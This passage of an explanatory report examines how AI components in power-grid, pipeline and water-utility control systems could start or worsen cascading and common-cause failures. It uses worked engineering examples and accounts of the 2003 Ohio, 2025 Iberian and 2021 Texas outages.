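# Cascading failure risk from AI in the control systems of power grids, pipelines and water utilities

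## Control systems, AI and cascading failure

Power grids, pipelines and water utilities depend on computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT), as distinct from information technology (IT), which handles business data. A fault in OT can open a circuit breaker, raise the pressure in a pipe or send poorly treated water to a town. Utilities have automated this equipment for decades and are now adding artificial intelligence, including models that forecast demand or detect faults, software that sets chemical doses, language-model assistants, and agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The risk is that an error in one of these components spreads through a physical network and into others, interrupting services that many people rely on.

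### From a sensor to an operator and back

At a waterworks that draws from a river, rain can make the water cloudy. The plant then needs more coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle. A meter at the inlet measures the cloudiness (turbidity) and sends an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs fixed control logic for equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC converts the signal to a number and passes it to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which operators use to monitor and control distant equipment. The number appears on a control-room screen, with an alarm if it crosses a limit. An operator tests a water sample, looks up the dose in a reference table and types in a new set-point, the target value that a controller tries to hold. The set-point goes back to the PLC, which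 speeds up the dosing pump.

Suppose the operator raises the dose from 20 to 30 milligrams per litre while 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour pass through the plant. The PLC multiplies dose by flow and raises the pump's delivery from 20 to 30 kilograms an hour. If the flow later falls by half, the PLC halves the delivery with no further command. A person chooses the target in a slow loop, and the PLC holds it in a fast one. Only the fast loop is closed-loop control, in which a system's output changes the equipment without a person approving each action. Much of the debate about AI in utilities is about whether software should take over the slow loop.

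Grids and pipelines work the same way over longer distances. Snam, Italy's main gas transport operator, runs its pipelines, compressor stations and storage sites through SCADA from a dispatching centre near Milan, according to Engineering News' *AVEVA technology playing pivotal role in ensuring Italy’s natural gas supply*. The pipeline company Enbridge trains its controllers for at least six months before they may run a console alone.

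Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s and arranges devices and networks in levels from 0 (the physical process) to 5 (the corporate network). The AI uses in the table below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025.

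| Purdue level | Typical equipment | In the waterworks | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Turbidity meter, dosing pump | Source of the data that train models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | PLC that runs the dosing pump | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Turbidity display and alarm | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
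| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings) | Record of doses and water quality | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | IT for planning, purchasing and billing | Orders for more coagulant | Language models and agents for office workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

### Fixed automation and AI

The PLC in the waterworks follows rules that an engineer wrote. Many PLCs run ladder logic, a programming language laid out like a relay wiring diagram, with rules such as "if the tank is low and the valve is open, start the pump". The same inputs and internal state always give the same output, and a tester can check the branches one by one. Many safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that bring a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit, use the same kind of logic. Utilities have also long used statistical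 models, such as regressions, for forecasting. CISA and its partners count all of these as AI in a broad sense, but their advice focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, which raise harder safety and security questions.

A machine-learning model derives its rule from data. Engineers can measure how well the model performs on past records, but they often cannot tell from the rule how it will respond to conditions missing from those records. In many uses, the model's output is only information. The Italian gas distributor Italgas, for instance, has a remote control system that collects pressure readings, levels of odorant (the chemical that lets people smell leaks) and alarms. Its algorithms predict malfunctions in the network, according to Italgas' *Smart gas grids*. With a learned controller, the model's output becomes the set-point or the command.

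Large language models answer a written prompt with text, usually with some built-in randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. The operator of most of California's grid began to pilot an assistant of this kind for maintenance requests in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a tool that retrieves past requests and operating procedures, flags odd entries and suggests next steps, while operators keep the final decision. If a busy engineer accepted an error by the tool, it would pass into the operator's reliability studies and market runs, which draw on those requests.

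AI agents can take a series of actions by themselves. The agents documented so far in the gas industry work mostly on the business side. The vendor release *NatGasHub.com Successfully Deploys Its 1,000th A.I. Agent* (2026) describes agents that collect data from pipeline companies' electronic bulletin boards and do routine work for gas schedulers, across more than 300 North American pipelines. In *Artificial intelligence*, Dominelli found that Italgas uses agents in claims management, the IT help desk and staff training.

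This fits the agencies' general picture of predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5. However, that division is already under commercial pressure. Atmos' *Empowering pipeline operators with AI‑driven simulations* advertises a language model as a source of set-points for fully autonomous pipeline control, with a hydraulic simulation to check its proposals. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that grids, factories and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee heads Dragos, which sells OT security monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in the warning, but deployments in water and power support the claim that AI is moving into the control loop.

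### Three deployments

K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses software to run the slow control loop that operators used to handle. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how models take in turbidity, acidity, temperature and conductivity, sort the raw water into one of ten types, predict the coagulant dose and adjust the dosing equipment. Other models run the remaining treatment steps, from the inlet valves to the ozone. The software repeats its analysis every one to five minutes, whereas operators needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water. By October 2025 K-water had extended the programme to 43 plants. The American Water Works Association reported that its visitors to the company's Hwaseong plant also found AI running the major processes. Shin credits the system with "zero human error", a measure that does not count the models'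 own errors.

In the power sector, Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, put an AI tool into full operation between January and May 2025. Generation and consumption must constantly match to hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz, and Swissgrid corrects imbalances by buying control energy, reserve power available at short notice. According to Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the tool predicts how much control energy the grid will need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators oversee the process and regularly check the results. At first the tool only made recommendations, and control-room staff hardly used it, partly because consulting it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, then automated the step. An AI tool may therefore not stay advisory if reviewing each recommendation is a burden, because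 managers then have a reason to remove the review.

At TC Energy, which operates about 58,000 miles of North American gas pipeline, supervisors in gas control still validate the optimisation tool's proposals before anyone carries them out. Every 15 minutes the tool, which combines machine learning with engineering models of the compressors, searches for a more fuel-efficient configuration at each US compressor station. *Natural gas pipeline operator drives major emissions reductions with AI-powered compression optimization*, a page by TC Energy's software supplier, AVEVA, reports that TC Energy implemented 180 recommendations between June 2023 and January 2025, or about nine a month.

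At that pace a person can consider each change. But K-water's software repeats its calculation between 288 and 1,440 times a day, and no operator could examine every result. An assessor therefore needs to know both the Purdue level at which a model runs and how far its output travels before a person approves it.

Closed-loop control does not require AI. CruxOCM (2026) reports that its automation software, which runs on top of a pipeline's SCADA system, cut manual commands by more than 82 per cent at one unnamed client, but the company does not claim that the software uses machine learning. A utility can take the person out of the loop while keeping written rules, or adopt learned rules while keeping the person in the loop.

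### Cascading and common-cause failures

In a cascading failure, one failure raises the stress on other parts of the system and makes them fail in turn. For example, two power lines that can each carry 100 megawatts might share a load of 120 megawatts, with 60 on each. If a storm knocks out the first line, all 120 megawatts shift to the second, which was working normally but now overheats and disconnects.

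In a common-cause failure, several parts fail from one shared cause, whether or not they affect one another. Suppose the same two lines carry only 40 megawatts each, but a technician has loaded the same wrong setting into the relays that protect them. A minor disturbance that both lines could have withstood trips both relays at once. Either line could have carried the whole load alone, but the spare capacity doesn't help because both lines are disconnected.

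The two cases have different remedies. In the first, a third line would stop the cascade because each line would carry 40 megawatts, and the loss of one would leave the other two carrying 60 each. In the second, a third line with the same relay setting would trip along with the others. Diversity would help there, such as a relay of another make or a setting that someone else has checked.

A shared cause of failure also makes backup equipment less protective than the usual calculation suggests. If two pumps each fail independently on one day in 100, both fail together on one day in 10,000. A software fault that stops both on one day in 1,000 makes joint failure about eleven times as likely, although each pump alone is almost as reliable as before.

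AI can contribute to either kind of failure. A wrong output from one controller can overload neighbouring equipment, while a flawed model that a vendor has installed at 40 sites can fail at all of them in the same week. Attacks can also follow the second pattern. Lee describes how the hacking group that Dragos calls ELECTRUM attacked distributed energy resources in Poland in December 2025, including the systems that manage renewable generation. An attacker who reaches many small generators through similar equipment can disable them together, even if no generator's failure strains the next. The two kinds can also combine, because losing many sites at once shifts their load onto whatever remains in service.

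### The joint guidance of December 2025

Three of the nine agencies behind the guidance are American: CISA, the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The others are the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies received contributions from the oil company BP, Australian infrastructure operators and five technology firms, most of which sell security products.

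The agencies organise their advice under four principles. Owners and operators should:

1. understand AI, including its particular risks, its secure development and the training that staff need;
2. consider whether a given use in OT justifies AI, and what it means for data, vendors and existing equipment;
3. establish governance and assurance, including testing;
4. embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can monitor the AI and the process can continue without it.

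The introduction uses different wording for the fourth principle, "safety and security practices", which is why summaries of the document do not always match. The advice is voluntary, and the agencies state that it creates no policy, imposes no requirement and overrides no existing legal duty.

The agencies list an "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions" under reliability in their table of risks, next to the warning that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They do not elaborate, but the waterworks may illustrate what they mean. Two actions are tightly coupled when one follows the other with little delay or slack. When operators set the dose by hand, half an hour or more could pass between a strange turbidity reading and a change at the pump, which gave someone time to notice that the meter was dirty and the river was clear. A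 controller that recalculates every few minutes can act on the false reading before anyone has looked at it, and the treatment steps downstream then receive water with the wrong dose. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies similarly say that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

Binding rules come from the bodies that regulate each sector. In the United States, private companies, public utilities and cooperatives run the power system. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and approves mandatory standards for the bulk power system, which is the interconnected generation and high-voltage transmission of North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes those standards. State commissions oversee most local distribution. Private companies run most pipelines.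 FERC decides whether to approve new interstate gas lines, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration regulates pipeline safety, and the Transportation Security Administration regulates pipeline security. Local public bodies run most water systems, under drinking-water rules that the Environmental Protection Agency sets and the states largely enforce. In the European Union, public and private companies run the electricity and gas transmission and distribution networks. National energy regulators oversee these companies, and an EU agency, ACER, coordinates the regulators' work. Municipal or private operators supply water, and national authorities enforce the EU's drinking-water directive. The EU's NIS2 directive requires member states to impose cybersecurity duties on larger operators in all three sectors.

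## How a physical failure spreads

A fault in a grid, a pipeline or a water system spreads according to physical laws, whatever caused it. For example, a fallen tree and a wrong set-point can overload the same power line. Physics also limits the time people have to respond, which ranges from about 90 seconds on the Spanish grid in 2025 to several hours in a town with a well-filled water tank.

### Losing one line

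Electric power divides among all the paths between generators and customers, with more flowing along paths of lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). Operators usually cannot send it down a chosen line as they would direct water with a valve. When one line disconnects, its power shifts to the others almost instantly.

Grid operators therefore have to prepare before anything fails. Under the N-1 criterion, a system with N elements in service must be able to lose any one of them, even the most important line or generator, and keep the rest within their limits.

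Suppose three equal parallel lines feed a city and each can carry at most 400 megawatts (MW). When the city takes 780 MW, each line carries 260. If one line trips, the other two carry 390 each and hold. When the city takes 840 MW, each line carries 280. If one trips then, the other two are loaded to 420 each, so they trip too and the city loses its whole supply. To withstand the loss of one line, the three together must carry no more than 800 MW, the capacity of two, even though their combined capacity is 1,200.

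Before the trip, the two cases look much the same on a control-room screen. Each line carries 65 per cent of its limit in the first case and 70 per cent in the second, and neither would trigger an alarm. Operators tell the cases apart by calculation. A program called a state estimator combines the available measurements with a model of the network to estimate voltages and flows. Contingency analysis then removes lines and generators from the model one at a time and checks what would overload.

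Even at 780 MW, the city can withstand only one line failure. After that, the two remaining lines would carry 390 MW each, and if one of them tripped, the last would have to carry all 780 MW. Operators must therefore bring the total down to 400 MW before anything else goes wrong, by starting power stations inside the city or cutting demand. The North American rules of 2003 allowed operators at most 30 minutes to make the system secure again, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official final report on that year's failure. A few areas prepare for two simultaneous losses, for example where two lines share the same towers and one lightning strike could disable both.

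An overloaded line may take many minutes to fail. The current heats the metal, which stretches and sags, and the line short-circuits if it comes too close to a tree or another wire. Operators can respond in that time if they know about the overload. Protective relays, which open circuit breakers when they detect a fault, can act in a fraction of a second, too fast for operators to respond.

### Frequency and voltage

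A grid must also keep its frequency and voltage within narrow ranges, and each can fail in a cascade of its own.

An interconnected grid runs at one frequency throughout. If generation falls short of demand, the spinning generators make up the difference from their rotational energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency. Suppose the generators on a 50-hertz grid hold 90,000 megawatt-seconds of rotational energy and the grid suddenly loses 1,500 MW. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1,500 ÷ (2 × 90,000), or about 0.4 hertz per second. Without any response, it would reach 49 hertz in under two and a half seconds. At that frequency, grids in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers automatically. Doubling the stored energy, or inertia, would halve the rate of fall.

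A power shortage lowers the grid's frequency. Low frequency can damage turbines, so power stations disconnect to protect them. Each disconnection deepens the shortage and makes the next more likely. The first shortage may come from a breakdown or from a bad demand forecast by a person or an AI model.

Voltage is more local. It depends on reactive power, the energy that flows in and out of the electric and magnetic fields around equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises voltage, and absorbing it lowers voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances on a loaded grid, so each region needs its own sources.

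A rise or fall in voltage can reinforce itself. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, which pulls the voltage down. Many devices then draw more current to get the same power, so the lines consume still more reactive power and the voltage may collapse. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. If it rises too far, generators disconnect to protect their equipment. Any that were absorbing reactive power stop doing so, and the voltage rises further. Low voltage and overloaded lines brought down the grid in Ohio in 2003, and high voltage brought down the Spanish grid in 2025.

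### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a failure that began in northern Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, with a combined demand of 61,800 MW. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The failure started on the network of FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron. At 13:31 a 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, so the area had to import more power. The load on the power lines rose but stayed well within the lines' ratings.

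Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing a single event. New data piled up behind it and overflowed its memory buffers. At 14:41 the server that hosted the program failed, and a backup server took over. But the program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, because both servers hosted the same stalled program.

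The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements, although screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Operators could have checked the readings by hand, but they did not know the alarms had stopped and took the lack of alarms to mean all was well. The servers had automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

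A second set of software was not working a few hundred miles away. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw reliability across the region, and its state estimator should have shown that FirstEnergy could no longer safely lose a line. An analyst had switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes while he fixed a data error, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. When colleagues noticed, the program still could not reach a solution, because its data listed a line in southern Ohio as in service when the line had tripped. MISO had no effective contingency analysis from 12:15 until 16:04.

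FirstEnergy then lost four major lines in an hour.

| Time | 345-kilovolt line | Load as share of emergency rating | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Over 120% | Relay treated the overload as a short circuit |

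The first three lines were all within their ratings when they failed. The Task Force identifies their common cause as trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall beneath them. The failures were also becoming a cascade, and from 15:39 the smaller 138-kilovolt lines around Akron began to sag and trip. One of them carried more than one and a half times its normal rating before it failed at 16:05:55, and the Sammis–Star line failed two seconds later.

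After that, operators could no longer stop the spread. Relays on other lines also responded to heavy flows and low voltages as if they were short circuits, and the failure broke up much of the north-eastern grid within about five minutes. The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented the blackout.

Conventional software therefore had a large part in the failure, mainly by hiding it. The Task Force did not identify any role for AI. The alarm program followed fixed logic, and the state estimator solved equations. Working alarms would have given the operators an hour between the first tree contact and the loss of Sammis–Star, though they might still have wasted it. American Electric Power, the neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, and a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the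 report because nothing on his own system confirmed it. The investigators also faulted the operators' emergency training and the company's failure to study how its network would behave under stress.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe, a cascade in which excessive voltage disconnected one generator after another.

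On a sunny spring day, solar output was high in the south-west and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Between 12:03 and 12:22, two sets of oscillations, rhythmic swings in power and voltage, passed through the grid. Spanish and French operators damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

Three weaknesses left Spain with few ways to bring the voltage down. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed fell in proportion to their output, even if the voltage was already too high. Some conventional power stations meant to regulate voltage absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. And operators had to switch shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage dipped,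 and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in service.

The table follows the final report and the summary of it in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and voltage rises; small wind and solar units cut output or disconnect | 208 MW, plus a 317 MW rise in net demand on local grids |
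| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current links to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops exporting | |

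The three large trips removed 2,010 MW of generation, and smaller losses brought the total to about 2,500 MW. These losses blacked out more than 31,000 MW of demand because every plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher. Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it was designed for low frequency and could not stop a cascade of high voltage.

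Spain's grid had little safety margin against high voltage even before the blackout of 28 April 2025 began. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Most of Europe stays between 380 and 420. Some Spanish plants disconnected at voltages below their required limits. The Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its grid side was 417.9 kilovolts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The report also found that many generators had protection settings that differed from the requirements, and that some tripped immediately, without the short delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass.

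The official accounts largely agree on this mechanism but differ over who was responsible. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) blames generators that disconnected wrongly or failed to regulate voltage. Red Eléctrica runs the Spanish grid, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The Government of Spain (2025) also pointed to the operator's planning. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten thermal power stations to control voltage that day, but one dropped out the evening before and the operator did not replace it for the midday hours. The European panel named no single cause and assigned no liability.

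Red Eléctrica also argues that the events went far beyond the N-1 criterion, which covers single failures. That description is fair, since the grid lost many plants within seconds, but the losses were linked because all of the plants faced the same rising voltage. A rule about single failures protects poorly against a condition that can trip dozens of plants together. Red Eléctrica adds that its daily calculations always assume generators follow the rules. On 28 April some did not, so the calculations could indicate that the grid was secure when it was not.

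UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that, in the expert panel's simulations, even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, since solar panels have no heavy spinning parts. More inertia slows a fall in frequency, but in this blackout the voltage failed first.

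AI has no role in any official account of the blackout and does not appear in ENTSO-E's tree of root causes. After an inquiry by more than 75 people, the Government of Spain found no evidence that a cyber-attack caused it. Ordinary automatic controls did contribute. The fixed power factor was a control setting, the early trips came from protection settings, and the panel traced the first oscillation to unstable power converters in southern Spain. Operators had set the direct-current link to a constant flow to calm the oscillations, and it kept exporting power while the Spanish grid collapsed. Red Eléctrica denies that this setting deprived the grid of support from Europe.

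Human control was no safer in this case. The unused shunt reactors could have absorbed reactive power, but once the voltage in Spain began its final climb, operators had less than a minute before the first large trip, which was too little time to connect them. The panel now recommends switching the reactors automatically. Operators in Ohio had an hour but lacked information.

### Pressure in pipelines

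Pipelines have a hazard of their own when a flow changes quickly. If a valve at the end of a long pipe slams shut, the liquid beside it stops while the liquid behind keeps coming. The column compresses, and a wave of high pressure runs back up the pipe. Engineers call this a surge or water hammer, and estimate it with the Joukowsky equation:

pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in flow speed

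If water flowing at 1.5 metres per second stops suddenly in a pipe where pressure waves travel at 1,000 metres per second, the pressure rises by 15 bar. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, so the rise is 1,000 × 1,000 × 1.5 = 1,500,000 pascals. This comes on top of the normal pressure, so a pipe that usually runs at 10 bar would briefly have to withstand 25 bar. The wave is slower in flexible plastic pipe, perhaps 400 metres per second, and the same stop would add only about 6 bar.

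The pressure rise depends on how quickly the valve closes. The pressure wave runs to the far end of the pipe, reflects from the tank or reservoir there, and returns as a wave of lower pressure. In a pipe 10 kilometres long, the round trip takes 20 seconds. If the valve shuts before the wave returns, the pressure rises by the full 15 bar. If the flow instead falls steadily over 60 seconds, the returning waves cancel much of the rise, which peaks nearer 5 bar.

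The flow rarely falls that evenly. In a long pipe, friction along the walls holds back the water more than a half-open valve does, so most of the slowing comes near the end of the valve's movement. A valve that takes a minute to close may therefore stop the water in a fraction of that time. Limits on a valve need to cover how fast it moves as well as where it ends up. The same applies to pumps, and to any controller that sends either of them a new set-point.

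If a pumping station partway along an oil pipeline stops, pressure waves travel along the line in both directions. Pressure rises upstream of the station, where arriving oil runs into slower oil, and drops downstream. The next station downstream may then shut itself down, because too little incoming liquid can damage its pumps, and its shutdown sends out another pair of waves. Relief valves and automatic shutdowns normally contain the pressure, but a section weakened by corrosion or digging may burst below its rated strength, as a damaged petrol pipeline did at Bellingham, Washington, in 1999.

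Natural gas is far less dense than oil or water and compresses easily, so pressure surges in gas pipelines are much smaller. Gas at about 70 bar might have a density of 55 kilograms per cubic metre and a wave speed of 400 metres per second. Stopping a flow of 10 metres per second would then raise the pressure by only about 2 bar. Gas networks usually fail by running short of supply. When a compressor stops or a field produces less, customers keep drawing gas and the pressure falls over hours.

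When supply to a gas pipeline falls short of demand, the gas already in the pipe, called linepack, covers the gap for a while. A pipe with an internal volume of 60,000 cubic metres releases roughly that volume of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure, for each bar of pressure it loses. If the pressure can fall by 10 bar and the shortfall is 100,000 cubic metres an hour, the linepack lasts about six hours. After that, compressors and customers that need a minimum pressure, often including gas-fired power stations, begin to shut down.

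### Pressure and storage in water systems

Water mains leak, but the pressure inside normally pushes clean water out through the cracks. If that pressure falls below the pressure of the surrounding groundwater, the flow reverses and dirty water enters the pipe. Contaminated water can also enter from a customer's premises, for instance through a hose left in a tank of chemicals.

Such a drop can be short. The surge formula also applies to falling pressure, so a pump that stops abruptly and slows the water by 0.4 metres per second sends a pressure drop of 4 bar along the main. If the main normally runs at 3.5 bar above atmospheric pressure, it would fall to 0.5 bar below atmospheric. The pressure may recover within seconds, so a screen that refreshes once a minute may not show the drop. Any contaminants that entered would remain after the pressure recovered, and the utility may have to flush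 the pipes, test the water and tell people to boil it.

A burst main or a long pumping failure lowers water pressure for longer and over a wider area. Pressure becomes too low on high ground first, because it falls by about one bar for every 10 metres of height. Firefighters can lower it further by opening hydrants, which draw a lot of water.

Unlike grid operators, water utilities can store their product cheaply. A tank on a hill maintains pressure without a pump. Suppose a half-full tank contains 2,000 cubic metres of water and supplies a town that uses 500 cubic metres an hour. If the pumps that fill the tank stop, the water lasts four hours. If a spare pump can still deliver 300 cubic metres an hour, the tank loses only 200 an hour and the water lasts ten hours.

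Those four hours have to cover noticing the fault, finding its cause, sending a crew and repairing the pump. A crew that arrives after two hours and needs three for the repair finishes an hour too late. The calculation also depends on an accurate level reading. If the gauge shows three-quarters full when the tank is half full, operators will believe they have six hours. Few utilities would let the tank run dry, because they keep some water for fires. A reserve of 500 cubic metres cuts the margin to three hours.

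Storage can also hide a fault, because customers notice nothing while the tank drains. When the tank runs low, they may all lose pressure together. Contaminated or wrongly dosed water may also sit in the tank for hours before it reaches the town. Operators have a chance to stop it if they test the water during that time, but if they find the problem late, they have thousands of cubic metres to discard.

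### Gas, power and water together

The Texas power crisis of February 2021 showed how a failure in one sector can spread to another and back again. During a long freeze, power stations lost fuel while the wells and plants that supplied it lost electricity. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, ordered rolling blackouts totaling 20,000 MW to prevent a complete collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to the official account, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), as quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

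In its summary of the findings, FERC links 87 per cent of the unplanned generation outages caused by fuel problems to natural gas. Equipment also froze at many power stations, which would have failed even with full gas pipes. FERC attributes 43.3 per cent of the fall in gas production to freezing temperatures and weather, and 21.5 per cent to power losses at wellheads, gathering lines and processing facilities.

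The second figure shows a feedback loop, since gas producers without electricity could not supply the power stations that would have generated it. How much this feedback contributed is less certain. FERC notes that the power losses could have come from rolling blackouts or from storm damage such as fallen lines, and only the blackouts would be an effect of the grid's own shortage. Cold started most of the trouble in both sectors, so it was a common cause as well as the start of a cascade.

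Such a loop dies out if each loss of generation causes a smaller one. Suppose every 1,000 MW of lost generation cuts off enough gas to disable another 300 MW. An initial loss of 1,000 MW would then cause further losses of 300 MW, 90 MW, 27 MW and so on, for a total of about 1,430 MW. If each loss instead caused another of equal size, the total would keep growing until someone intervened or nothing was left to fail. Utilities can weaken the loop by exempting gas facilities from rolling blackouts, if they know which circuits supply those facilities.

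Water systems depend on power more directly. The river waterworks described earlier needs electricity for its intake pumps, turbidity meter, PLC and dosing pump, and for the pumps that lift treated water to the tank on the hill. Some towns can rely on gravity for part of their supply, but most cannot treat and deliver water for long without a grid connection or generators. Power can also depend on water systems, because many thermal power stations need cooling water, although they often draw it from a river or the sea rather than the public mains.

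In the Iberian blackout, power took up to 16 hours to return in parts of Spain. The town with the half-full tank would have run out of water after four hours, and even a full tank would have lasted only eight. To last 16 hours at 500 cubic metres an hour, the town would need 8,000 cubic metres of stored water, twice what the tank can hold, or a backup generator for the pumps. The generator would need diesel, which filling stations cannot pump without electricity.

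Communications also tend to fail during power cuts. According to Power Magazine, voice systems broke down at Spanish and Portuguese distribution companies and power stations during the blackout, which slowed the restoration of power. The expert panel wants grid operators and key generators to be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without relying on public telephone networks. A water utility whose remote pumping stations report over those networks may be unable to monitor its tanks just as it begins to depend on the water stored in them.

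## How one AI component can start or worsen a failure

An AI component can damage a physical system only if someone or something acts on its output, or fails to act because of it. An engineer can therefore trace the possible harm before connecting the component, by answering four questions:

1. What are its inputs, and where do they come from?
2. What is its output?
3. Who or what acts on the output, and how quickly?
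4. What would stop a bad output before it affected the equipment?

The table answers them for four typical components.

| Component | Inputs | Output | Who or what acts on it | What could stop a bad output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast for a city | Weather, past demand, calendar | Expected megawatts for each hour of the next day | Planners choosing which power stations to run | A second forecast, or live measurements if a power station can still start in time |
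| Dosing model at a waterworks | Turbidity, acidity, temperature | Coagulant dose | The PLC, within minutes | A dose limit in the PLC, a second meter, a laboratory test |
| Learned controller of solar output | Voltages at a few points | Cuts in each plant's output | The plants' power converters, almost at once | A voltage check that uses other meters, protective relays |
| Language-model assistant | Procedures, maintenance records, the operator's question | Written advice | The operator | The operator's own calculation, an interlock that blocks forbidden switching |

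A check on an AI component may miss the component's errors if both rely on the same information. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) proposes a language model that decides how much water to drain from a treatment plant's tanks, and for how long. Its inputs include predicted peak tank levels, the estimated time until failure, and passages from the plant manual on alarm limits and forbidden actions. The model's output must fit a fixed format, and software evaluates each option before the plant acts. The format requirement would block a garbled command but not a wrong quantity in the right format. If the predicted tank level is wrong and the evaluation starts from that prediction, the software may also approve the wrong quantity.

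### Wrong forecasts

Suppose the planners for the city with three power lines forecast that demand will peak at 780 MW. At that level, the city can lose any one line without a blackout, so the planners leave its own power station off. Demand then reaches 840 MW. Nothing fails at first, but the 60 MW underestimate has removed the safety margin, so when a line touches a tree and fails, the city blacks out. An investigator would easily find the tree contact but might overlook the forecast error.

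A much smaller error would have been enough. The lines are secure up to 800 MW, so the margin was only 20 MW, or 2.5 per cent. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) compares models on Texas demand from 2024 and 2025. The average error of one neural network that uses weather data was 1,402 MW, or 2.2 per cent, and rose to 2,710 MW, or 4.3 per cent, during extreme events. The city's margin would just cover an error of 2.2 per cent, but not one of 4.3 per cent. Demand is usually harder to forecast for a single city than for a state, because local errors partly cancel out across a state.

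A simpler method, linear regression, did worse in the same comparison, with an average error of 11.1 per cent. An average does not show when a model errs or in which direction. An overestimate wastes money on power stations that nobody needed. According to *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), an underestimate can force an operator to start expensive fast reserves, buy emergency power at more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour or, in extreme cases, order rolling blackouts. Developers can penalise underestimates more heavily in training, but a model may then reduce them simply by inflating every forecast. A buyer should therefore ask how often and how far a model errs in each direction, especially on the days with the least spare capacity.

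Contingency analysis would reveal the problem as soon as demand passed 800 MW, because it works from live measurements. But if the city's power station needs six hours to start, operators can only cut demand until then or hope that no line fails.

### Bad and missing measurements

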